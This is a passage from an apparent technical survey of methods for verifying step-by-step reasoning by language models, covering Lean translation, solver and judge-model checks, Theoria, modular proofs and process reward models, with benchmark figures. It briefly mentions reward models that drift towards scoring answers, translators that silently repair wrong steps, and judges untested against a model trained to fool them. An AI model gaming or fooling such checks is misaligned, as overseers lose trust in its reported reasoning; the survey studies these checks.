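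For this reason, Safe doesn't reject a solution because of one failed step, as a verifier for programs would. It gives each step one of four labels (no check needed, not translated, proved, not proved), and a small neural network converts the sequence of labels into a score for the whole solution. Safe combines this score with one from a *process reward model*, a model trained to score each step of a chain of thought. The purpose is to choose the best of five answers to the same problem. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, the results for Llama 3.1 were:

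| Way of choosing an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 49.1% |
| Most frequent of five answers | 50.5% |
| Score from the four labels | 55.1% |
| Best process reward model | 58.1% |
| Both scores together (Safe) | 60.0% |

At least one of the five answers was correct for 70.8% of the problems, so no method of choosing among them could have exceeded that accuracy. The formal checks supplement the process reward model with evidence for a statistical estimate, but they do not prove that the chosen solution is correct.

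*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stricter standard. The system treats every sentence of a proof as a claim to verify in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and moves on only when Isabelle accepts it. If a sentence fails, the user can reword it without losing the earlier ones, or put it on hold and continue as if it were true. In a test on correct solutions to school maths problems, 6.1% of the solutions passed at the first attempt, compared with 5.3% when the model translated each solution as a whole. With up to ten retries for each failed sentence, 27.9% passed. In half of the solutions, no sentence passed. The test used a model with 8 billion weights and only Isabelle's basic library, so a stronger system should do better, but these figures show how often such a checker can reject good reasoning.

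They also edited 100 number theory solutions to make their sentences easier to check one by one, and the share that passed rose from 6% to 12%. Turing's column totals made his sum easier to check in much the same way.

### Proof states as intermediate points

Lean has its own kind of state. A *proof state* is a list of the claims that remain to be proved, each with the assumptions available for proving it, so it has more in common with an assertion than with the values of variables. A *tactic* is a command that turns one proof state into another. To prove that n² is divisible by 4 if n is even, for example, the states might be:

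| Assumptions | Still to prove |
|---|---|
| n is even | n² is divisible by 4 |
| n = 2k | n² is divisible by 4 |
| n = 2k | 4k² is divisible by 4 |
| – | nothing |

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, point out that prose proofs mostly give the intermediate claims and skip the obvious reasons for them, while Lean proofs give the tactics and omit the states in between. A reader has to use Lean's display to see those states. Their method first has a model extract a sequence of formal states from the prose, then looks for tactics that lead from each state to the next. Like Floyd's method, it starts with the assertions and then proves each step separately. Wang, Yang and colleagues report a higher success rate than earlier methods on a standard set of problems, with far fewer attempts by the prover.

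The method is better suited to proving theorems than to checking arguments, because the Lean proof may follow a different route from the prose solution. In one competition problem, a, m and c are non-negative whole numbers that add up to 12, and the task is to show that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112. The prose solution rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13 and uses the fact that the product is largest when all three factors are equal, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 − 13 = 112. The Lean proof instead goes through the possible values of a, m and c, so it would be valid even if the prose solution contained a mistake. For problems like this one, Wang and colleagues instruct the model to ignore the original proof. They also rewrite solutions that lack rigour before translating them, which helps to prove the theorem but could remove the error that a checker is looking for.

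### A wrong step in a proof about a loop

Translation errors do less damage when a reliable check comes afterwards. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, use a model's prose to help it find loop invariants, which a conventional verifier then checks against the program. Their example is a loop that makes m passes:

```
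a := 0;  j := 1;
while j ≤ m do
    a := a + 1  or  a := a − 1;
    j := j + 1
```

The task is to prove that a ends up between −m and m. A model proposed the invariants that a is between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j is at least 1. Both are true, but they are not enough to prove this. When the loop stops, j is known only to be greater than m, so these invariants would allow m = 3, j = 10 and a = 9.

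When told only that its invariants were insufficient, the model replaced the limits on a with −m and m. The loop body doesn't preserve these, because a could be m before a pass and m + 1 after it. The researchers' tool, LORIS, therefore has the model explain in prose why the postcondition should follow. In the example, the model went from "j > m" to "j = m + 1" without giving a reason. A second session with the model translated each step into an implication, and a solver found that "if j > m, then j = m + 1" is false. LORIS reported this step to the model, which then added the missing invariant, j ≤ m + 1. Together with j > m, this gives j = m + 1.

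LORIS checks each step separately. When it finds a false implication, it assumes the conclusion and continues, so it can find other errors in the same proof. With GPT-4.1, it found suitable invariants for 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs, and 140 of those programs needed the feedback in every successful run. It succeeded in 93.1% of all runs, compared with 84.9% for the better of two rival methods.

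Li and colleagues also compared 108 translated steps by hand with the original prose and found that 90 (83%) were correct. Some errors came from steps that only divide an argument into cases. In others, the model confused a change of state with an equation. For example, the command x := x + 1 adds 1 to x, but the equation x = x + 1 is false for every number. Such an error can make LORIS report a nonexistent mistake or miss a real one. The verifier would still reject a wrong invariant, but VeriCoT has no such check if it mistranslates a step.

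### When translation repairs the mistake

Measuring translation errors on a larger scale requires steps whose correctness is already known. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) started with 1,179 solutions to maths problems that human experts had found free of errors, and extracted 12,784 steps, each with the earlier claims it depends on. A model then changed each step slightly to make it wrong. Three models judged that 97.8% of these changes had worked, and people who checked 219 examples largely agreed.

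The test is to translate both versions into Lean and have a prover try to prove each translation and its negation. There are two clear signs of failure:

- In *error induction*, the step is correct but its translation is false. The checker would reject a good step.
- In *silent correction*, the step is wrong but its translation is true. The checker would pass a bad step.

In Floyd's terms, error induction makes a checker incomplete, and silent correction makes it inconsistent.

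One of the correct steps said that the cubes of an equation's three solutions, a, b and c, add up to 3. A translator called Herald kept the condition that the product of a, b and c is 1 but left out the equation. The prover refuted the translated statement with 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1.

Silent corrections take many forms:

| Wrong step | Translation into Lean | Translator |
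|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | StepFun |
| A line segment is 12 units long (it is 13). | 12 = 12 | GPT-5.2 |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | If change = amount paid + total cost, then change = amount paid + total cost. | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45). | The same, but x has to be a natural number. | Kimina |

Lean correctly accepts all four theorems, but only StepFun's corrects the mathematics. GPT-5.2's keeps only the number, and Claude's assumes the claim it was supposed to test. Kimina's is true because no natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise.

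Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained for translation and four general models. All the specialised models often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, had the highest rate of silent correction on the three hardest of the four problem sets. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training, which rewards statements that Lean can prove. When they replaced the model-made changes with simpler rule-based ones, the share of wrong steps that Goedel turned into provable theorems rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets.

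The general models made fewer silent corrections, and the best two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better overall than every specialised model on all four sets. They are much larger. They also had instructions to keep any mathematical errors, with examples of how to do so, which may explain part of the difference.

The benchmark gives only a lower bound on the number of unfaithful translations. An example doesn't count as a failure if the prover can prove neither the theorem nor its negation. A translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong one into 0 = 1 would also get a perfect score, even though its theorems would be unrelated to the steps.

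Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) looked for changes of meaning directly. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, they report that 19% of a leading translator's outputs in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original. One common error is to reverse the order of "every" and "some", which turns the true statement "for every whole number there is some larger one" into the false statement "there is some whole number larger than every other". They also list leaving out a condition and choosing the wrong type of number, as Herald and Kimina did.

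Even the translations that researchers use as a standard contain many errors. An audit reported in *Ground False* found that 204 of 367 reference translations (56%) from ProofNet, a benchmark of formal mathematics, were unfaithful to the original, and that 104 of these were mathematically false. Lean can't detect such a mismatch because it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points out. Cornish and colleagues suggest training translators on false statements as well as true ones, so that they learn to preserve errors instead of repairing them.

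## Prose steps judged in prose

Many arguments have no formal version that Lean or a solver could check. A reader can still leave the step and the assertions in prose and ask a judge model whether one follows from the other. The meaning of each sentence then depends only on the judge's interpretation, so the main methods are designed to make each question small enough for a model to answer reliably.

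### Numbered premises

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, could barely tell valid chains of thought from faulty ones when asked to check a whole chain at once. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Ling, Fang and colleagues gave it 600 chains, half of them faulty. It accepted 97% of the valid chains and 93% of the faulty ones.

Their alternative, *Natural Program*, is a format in which a model numbers the facts in a question and then lists the numbers of the claims that each step uses. One of their examples goes roughly like this:

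1. March had 0.81 inches of rain.
2. April had 0.35 inches less than March.
3. The question is how much rain April had.
4. (by 2) April had 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches.

The judge sees only step 4 and the claim it cites, claim 2. The answer is right, but the step fails because claim 2 doesn't contain 0.81. The model should have cited claim 1 as well. Floyd's checker works under the same restriction. Here the cited claims are the precondition and the new claim is the postcondition.

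With this format, GPT-3.5 accepted 85% of the valid chains and rejected 54% of the faulty ones, for an average accuracy of 69% instead of 52%. The average was 57% when the judge saw all the earlier claims, and 53% when it saw only the cited claims but had no worked example in its prompt, so the method needed both the restriction to cited claims and the example. On school maths problems, the judge correctly assessed about 84% of both valid and faulty chains, but on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, it rejected only 6% of the faulty ones.

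Natural Program lets a step use common knowledge without citing it. If someone eats four apples a day, a step can calculate the total for November without a numbered claim that November has 30 days. The judge should reject the step if it uses 29 days instead. This is convenient, but the judge must then decide which unstated premises are acceptable.

Sometimes the judge misses an error because a word has two meanings. In one example, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, receives more pennies, and wants to know how many pennies she has. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into 250 pennies, treating a penny as an amount of money instead of a coin. The check did not catch this, because the arithmetic is correct and "pennies" can have either meaning.

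### Theoria's rule about changes

Saldivar and Slivinski designed Theoria, which they modelled partly on Hoare's triples, to bring hidden premises into the open. It works as follows:

1. A model solves the problem, using web search where it is unsure.
2. A model rewrites the solution as a sequence of states, each of which is a list of claims.
3. The rewritten solution gives a justification for every move from one state to the next. This is a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem.
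4. Judge models, with separate instructions for each kind of justification, compare the states before and after each move.
5. If the judges accept the initial state and every move, Theoria certifies the answer. Otherwise it tries a limited number of repairs and, if these fail, declines to certify.

The main rule, *completeness of change*, requires the justifications to account for every difference between one state and the next. In a program, the language's definition ensures that r := r − y changes only r. Prose has no such definition, so Theoria's judges have to compare the two lists of claims and look for any difference the justifications don't cover.

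For example, suppose a museum ticket costs $12, children under 16 pay half, and Lena is at secondary school. A model writes, "Lena is at secondary school, so she pays half. Her ticket costs $6." The hidden premise is that Lena is under 16. Theoria might rewrite the solution like this:

| Claim added to the state | Justification | What the judge should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Lena is under 16. | given in the problem | Reject: the problem doesn't give her age. |
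| Lena pays half price. | given in the problem (the museum's rule) | Accept: the rule covers anyone under 16. |
| Lena's ticket costs $6. | computation: 12 ÷ 2 = 6 | Accept. |

A reader could easily miss the assumption about Lena's age in the original two sentences. The table lists it as a separate claim with a false justification. A citation wouldn't help, because a judge with web search would find that many secondary schools have pupils aged 16 and over.

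Saldivar and Slivinski distinguish two ways an error can get through. In an *exposure failure*, the format never presents the error to the judge as something to check. In a *judge failure*, the format does present it, but the judge accepts it. They argue that completeness of change reduces exposure failures, because a hidden premise has to appear as a change that no justification covers. They do not claim that it makes judges more reliable, and they note that judges trained on the same data may miss the same errors.

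### Certified answers and planted errors

The main test of Theoria used 200 random questions from HLE-Verified Gold, a cleaned-up set of expert-level exam questions. Content filters blocked six and crashes removed nine more. Theoria certified 105 of the remaining 185 answers, and 96 of those matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4% (95% confidence interval 84.5% to 95.4%).

Judging answers as a whole worked just as well. Two models gave each answer a single confidence score, and the researchers took each model's 105 highest-scoring answers. Claude Opus was right about 97 of them (92.4%) and OpenAI's Codex about 98 (93.3%), differences small enough to be chance. When the number was left to Opus, it certified 148 answers, of which 134 (90.5%) were correct. Theoria was stricter but not noticeably more precise, and 58 of the 80 answers it declined were correct.

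Theoria and Opus shared only two mistakes. Of the 77 answers both certified, 74 (96.1%) were right. Unlike a confidence score, Theoria also leaves a written record that a person can challenge line by line. But these figures are about final answers, so they don't show how many accepted steps were valid.

Theoria certified 34 of 65 answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 33 of those 34 were correct. It certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where solutions are harder to divide into separately justified moves.

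Planted errors are a more direct test of the checking. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 proofs in 15 fields, each with one error, and had GPT-5.5 check them both in Theoria's format and as a whole:

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught in Theoria's format | Caught by whole-proof judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
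| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95%) | 19 (95%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Checking with Theoria's format caught 12 errors that the whole-proof judge missed, and missed one that the judge caught. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0017).

Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that the format would help with hidden premises and fabricated citations but not with the other errors, and they treat the result as confirmation. The result strongly supports the prediction about hidden premises. The rest was hardly tested, because the whole-proof judge missed only two of the 43 errors in the last three categories, so even a format that helped with every kind of error could have caught at most two more there.

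Unlike the whole-proof judge, Theoria's judges saw one move at a time, had instructions for each kind of justification, and compared the states before and after each move. Any of these differences could explain the gap on hidden premises, so the experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of completeness of change.

Saldivar and Slivinski list other limits. Nobody has tested Theoria against a model trained to fool its judges. No software marks the differences between states, so the judges find them by reading. If the rewriting paraphrases a whole state when only one phrase needs to change, the real change is hard to find. Three kinds of justification are also too few for statistics or experimental science.

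### When the hidden premise stays hidden

Completeness of change requires a justification for every claim that enters a state. It doesn't require every claim that the argument needs to enter a state. The model that rewrites Lena's case could leave out her age:

| Claim added to the state | Justification |
|---|---|
| Lena pays half price. | given in the problem (the museum's rule) |
| Lena's ticket costs $6. | computation: 12 ÷ 2 = 6 |

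Every change now has a justification. To reject the first line, the judge has to notice that the museum's rule requires an age and that the state doesn't include Lena's. A reader of the original prose had the same task. The judge's task is somewhat easier because there are only a few claims to read, but the format no longer shows what is wrong.

Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that an error with no visible effect on the state escapes any checker of this kind. Lena's case is less extreme because the unjustified claim, that she pays half, is visible, though the reason it is unjustified is not. Theoria therefore exposes the hidden premise only if the model that rewrites the solution notices it. The 90.6% detection rate doesn't distinguish planted premises that appeared as claims from those that did not.

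A solver would reject the shorter version, provided that the translation was right, because it would find a counterexample in which Lena is 17. A judge model has to think of that case itself, and models tend to fill in what is missing instead. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle with a rule of the form "if A and B, then C". One model's solution went from A and B to C without citing the rule. The solver rejected the step, but the judge models accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves.

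Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of checker with human experts. Judge models that were given a reference solution agreed with the experts on 77% to 87% of steps. A solver given a translation of the steps agreed on 98% to 99%, without a reference solution. The test puzzles were originally formulas, which makes them unusually easy to translate back, so the solver's advantage would be smaller on ordinary prose.

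In real proofs, unjustified premises can be stated or left unstated. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examined eight attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash at research problems and found that each relied on an unjustified claim. In one attempt, the model wrote a false claim about two probability measures and called it "a fundamental result". In another attempt at the same problem, it used a formula from ordinary algebra in a setting where the formula fails, without stating any assumption.

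Their detection tool searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and passed the sentences it found to a judge model. This caught the problem in four proofs. In the other four, the premise was implicit, as with the algebra formula, so the tool never passed it to the judge. In Saldivar and Slivinski's terms these are exposure failures, so they don't show whether a judge would have detected the missing condition if asked about the right step.

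Other evidence suggests that judges are poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, altered 450 correct maths solutions. When they replaced one step with an illogical one and asked three judge models whether it followed, the models caught 83% to 95% of the replacements, but also rejected 10% to 30% of the original, correct steps. The researchers also deleted steps from the middle of the solutions and asked the models to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. The average scores stayed around 3 even with 70% of the middle steps gone.

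A deleted step differs slightly from a hidden premise, since the remaining steps may still follow from the problem and a good reader could fill the gap. The models in the study, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, are also well behind current ones. But a solution missing most of its middle steps should not look nearly complete, and the judges seem to have taken smooth prose as a sign that nothing was missing.

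### Premises that everyone assumes

A checker that rejected every hidden premise would reject most good arguments. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a model expand each step of a proof and list the claims from the proof, outside results, and trivial background facts that the step depends on. Each outside result needed its own proof or a precise citation. On 21 research-level proofs, the method rejected all 10 invalid ones but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. A judge that read each proof as a whole rejected 8 of the invalid ones.

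These cases arose from unstated conventions. One proof concerned a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group and relied on the subgroup being *linear*, meaning that its elements can be represented as matrices. Specialists take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The model lacked this convention and would not add linearity as an assumption. The whole-proof judge missed that the step depended on linearity and accepted it.

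Theoria's procedure for conventions can accept a step that the judges rejected by adding one assumption to the proof, provided that people in the field make the assumption by default, a published source states it, and it fully resolves the objection. Theoria records the assumption so that a reader can disagree with it. These conditions would exclude "Lena is under 16", but Saldivar and Slivinski warn that the procedure may treat an ambiguous assumption as standard.

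People don't always agree on these cases either. In the contract study *Know Your Limits*, the human annotators disagreed mostly about whether the text supported a claim or left it open. So a judge that matched one annotator perfectly would still be wrong by another's standard.

There is also more than one way to fill a gap. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) had a model link the same premise and conclusion with one, two or three intermediate claims. (An *enthymeme* is an argument with an unstated premise.) In Lena's case, one could add either "secondary-school pupils pay half" or both "secondary-school pupils are under 16" and "Lena is under 16". The number of unstated premises in a step therefore depends on how finely someone divides it.

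### Proofs in self-contained modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) divides a proof into modules instead of states. Each module contains its premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, all in prose. A module may rely on the conclusions of other modules, as long as the dependencies are not circular. When a judge model checks a module, it is given the conclusions that the module relies on, but not their proofs. The judge assumes those conclusions are correct and checks that the conditions for using them hold.

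One example is an AI-written solution to an olympiad problem about a set of numbers, S. An early module shows that S never contains both d and −d. A later module uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} contains no such pair but has numbers of both signs. The two passages are far apart in the original solution. In the rewritten version, the judge had both the earlier conclusion and the later argument, and it caught the mistake.

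As in Theoria, a model does the rewriting and could fix an error or introduce one. Barkallah and colleagues tell the model not to fix anything, and a second check compares each module with the original. Skipping this check reduced accuracy only slightly and saved about a quarter of the cost.

Barkallah and colleagues also prove that if every module is short and nested only a few levels deep, the amount of text a model has to read for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. The same is true of Floyd's conditions, which concern one command each. The theorem covers the size of the checks but not their accuracy, and they rely on experiments to show that models do better with less to read.

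In those experiments, the researchers repeated each check several times and kept every error that any run reported. They compared the results with those of a judge that read the original proof:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems | Both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but modules gave 28% fewer false alarms per proof. |
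| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected | Modules led to more of the known errors with fewer false alarms, but both methods missed roughly 40%. |
| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI-written research proofs with 24 errors that expert referees had found | In one run, modules led to 66% of the errors and the ordinary judge found 54%, with equally few false alarms. |

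The advantage is consistent, but 24 errors in 16 proofs are too few to measure its size well. The 54% and 66% also come from a stricter test than the other figures, because the judge had to explain what was wrong as well as where.

After the separate module checks, a further model, the *calibrator*, reads all the reported errors together with the original solution. In the competition test, it discards false alarms, grades each step again and can add errors that the module checks missed. When the researchers told it to accept the module verdicts unchanged, the results fell below those of the ordinary judge. The module checks therefore work more like notes for the calibrator, which still has to judge the whole proof, whereas the local checks in Floyd's method are enough to establish the conclusion.

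### How large a step should be

When a judge model checks reasoning steps, the size of the steps affects its verdict, whereas a successful Hoare-style proof establishes the same result however its assertions are spaced.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification* (2026), treat step size as one of two settings. The other is how much earlier text the judge sees. They first tested small steps on number triangles, where each row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above. About half of the triangles had one wrong digit. The scores below, for the model Qwen2.5-72B, combine the share of correct triangles it accepted and the share of faulty ones in which it found the first wrong sum:

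| Numbers in the top row | Additions | Whole triangle at once | One addition at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

The model can add two four-digit numbers but loses track when it has to check 28 sums together, even though its written answer appears to go through them one by one. A calculator would be more reliable. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a review of verification methods, points out that the size of the steps doesn't determine what the verdicts are based on, since either a judge model or an objective test could check the same steps.

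Ordinary solutions don't divide so neatly, so Fang and colleagues had the judge check them one paragraph at a time, showing it all the paragraphs it had already accepted. On olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-32B found the first error in 55.0% of faulty solutions this way, up from 22.4% when it judged each solution as a whole. But it also accepted fewer of the correct solutions, 79.9% instead of 90.0%.

Paragraphs with full context also did better than PARC, a method in which a model first picks out the premises that each step needs. On a set of competition problems, the combined scores were 72.7 for paragraphs and 66.5 for PARC. Fang and colleagues attribute the gap to mistakes in picking the premises. In the Natural Program experiments, the judge did better when it saw fewer premises, but there the model cites its premises while it writes the solution. In PARC, a model has to work them out afterwards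 from prose that may not mention them, and a judge that doesn't get a necessary premise will reject a good step.

Barkallah and colleagues compared several arrangements on the same 200 competition solutions, which makes it easier to see what matters:

| What the judge reads in each call | Compared with judging the original proof as a whole |
|---|---|
| One module, with a calibrator at the end | Better |
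| The whole proof, rewritten as modules | Better, but by less |
| One original step, with the full solution as context | More cautious: fewer false alarms, but many more missed errors |
| One original step, with only the problem statement | Much worse |

The solutions averaged 9.3 original steps and the rewritten versions averaged 9.9 modules, so the number of checks was almost the same. Splitting the work into small pieces therefore could not have produced the improvement by itself. Writing down the premises and conclusion of each piece helped even when the judge read everything at once. A step is often impossible to check in isolation. For example, nobody can assess "so this is at most 5" without knowing what "this" is.

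The right size can also vary within a proof. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) have the judge check the whole proof first. If it finds no error, it concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and they reject the proof as soon as it finds an error. Obvious mistakes therefore take one check to catch, and only proofs that pass it get a closer reading. With three rounds, GPT-5-mini caught 82% of the faulty solutions in a set of 1,000, up from about 66% with a single reading, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

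For some of those rejections, the answer key was wrong. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 solutions that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had marked correct. Nine contained a serious error that the graders had missed, nine had a small slip, and only two of the objections were baseless. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Closer reading by a strong judge mostly finds real problems, but a weak judge given more chances to object will often raise baseless objections.

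## Step scores used in training

Process reward models learn to score reasoning steps by training on many examples that people or software have labelled. Each score is usually a number between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes two main uses for the scores. Developers can generate several solutions to a problem and keep the one with the best scores, as Safe does. They can also use the scores as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. The usual alternative is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer.

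### Labels from human readers

The best-known human labels come from OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4. One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solution calls the numerator x, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and goes from there to 5x = 6x − 14, so x is 14. Each step received one of three labels:

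- *Positive* means that the step is correct, easy to verify and makes progress towards the solution.
- *Neutral* means that it is correct and easy to verify but makes no progress, such as rewriting 5x = 6x − 14 as 6x − 14 = 5x.
- *Negative* covers everything else.

The labels record usefulness as well as correctness, whereas a Hoare triple can be true of a command that does nothing useful. The labellers knew the right final answer, and in most of the work they stopped at the first step they labelled negative. They mainly saw solutions that the current reward model had scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, since each probably contained a mistake the model had missed.

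The reward model is a language model. It predicts a label after each step, and training adjusts its weights to make the human label more probable. When it scores a new solution, it gives each step a probability of being correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06. Every step with a probability below 1 lowers the score, whereas Hoare's rule of composition combines proofs of the individual steps into a proof of the whole program.

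Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used the reward model trained on step labels to select one solution per problem. The selected solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 newer exam questions, this method was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most frequent answer. The two reward models were trained on different data, but step labels also gave better results than final-answer labels in smaller experiments where only the labels differed. In those experiments, the step labels came from the large reward model instead of people.

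The study didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Its accuracy figures are now out of date, but researchers still use its labels, called PRM800K, as a standard of comparison.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a model that continues each solution eight times from the step being labelled. Software then compares the final answers with the known one. The step's *hard label* is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. Its *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

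Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 24, which is 408. Three possible first steps might give these results:

| First step | Is it true? | Human label | Continuations that reach 408 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | yes | positive | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 × 20 = 320 | no (it is 340) | negative | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 17 × 24 is the sum of seventeen 24s | yes | neutral | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

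After "17 × 20 = 320", the model usually corrects the error, so a false step gets a high label. The step that describes 17 × 24 as the sum of seventeen 24s is true, but the model makes a mistake in the long addition every time, so this step gets the lowest possible label. A checker that followed these labels would be neither consistent nor complete in Floyd's sense.

The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. A stronger model might add the seventeen numbers correctly every time, which would change the label from 0 to 1 even though the step is the same. Unlike a verification condition, which concerns one command regardless of what follows, a continuation label is a forecast about everything after the step.

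Researchers have not always distinguished between the two. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) noted that the literature had no formal definition of a correct step, and proposed one under which the final answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. By this definition, "17 × 20 = 320" is a correct step, because some solutions that contain it end with the correct answer, 408. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes another option, rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. If the chance was 50% before the false step and 75% after it, the step would earn 0.25.

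Forecasts are still useful when the goal is right answers. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with step scores as rewards, and its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%. On competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step scores and to 31.3% with outcome scores. The forecasts also mostly match human judgement on easy problems. In *SPARE* (2025), labels from sampled continuations agreed with human labels on about 85% of steps in school maths solutions.

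### Finding errors and choosing answers

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the sources of labels directly. They trained the same 7-billion-weight model on each kind and tested it in two ways. In one test, it chose among eight solutions to a problem. The other was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which a verifier has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions:

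| Source of the labels | Training examples | Right answers when choosing from eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (the researchers' data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, although it had the fewest examples. The model trained on the researchers' own continuation labels was slightly better at choosing answers but much worse at finding errors. A simple vote among the eight solutions gave the right answer 66.2% of the time, and none of the four models chose as well.

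A reward model can do well at choosing answers while missing bad steps, because many solutions contain a mistake but still reach the right answer. ProcessBench includes 521 such solutions. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the mistake in 3.8% of them, averaged over four sets of problems, and the model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Several other public reward models gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models had drifted towards scoring the answer instead of the reasoning.

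To fix this, they kept only the examples where the continuations and a judge model agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the data. A larger model trained this way scored 78.3 on ProcessBench.

### Harder tests

The same large reward model scored only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of AI-written competition solutions that Barkallah and colleagues later used to test their modules. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5, which had no special training as a verifier, scored 69.7 at finding the first error.

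Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, even though the step can be valid by Hoare's standard. If a solution wrongly claims that x = 5 and continues "so x + 1 = 6", the second claim follows from the first. The label records whether the solution has established the claim, whereas a verification condition only covers whether the claim follows from the one before. Lightman and colleagues mostly avoided this choice because their labellers stopped at the first error.

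A newer source of labels is the proof assistant Lean. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence came with a Lean command for the same step. The models didn't see Lean's response, so they couldn't repair their mistakes. The researchers labelled the steps before the first failed command "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". Another model call removed failures that concerned only Lean's syntax and checked that the prose matched the commands. This produced 152,005 labels without human labellers. The researchers then trained verifiers that read only the prose.

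As in the translation methods above, a successful Lean command is better evidence that a step is right than a failed one is that the step is wrong. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample before the final filtering, it disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that the formal version mostly caused. In the two largest remaining categories, Claude Opus 5 still considered 26 of 60 rejected steps sound.

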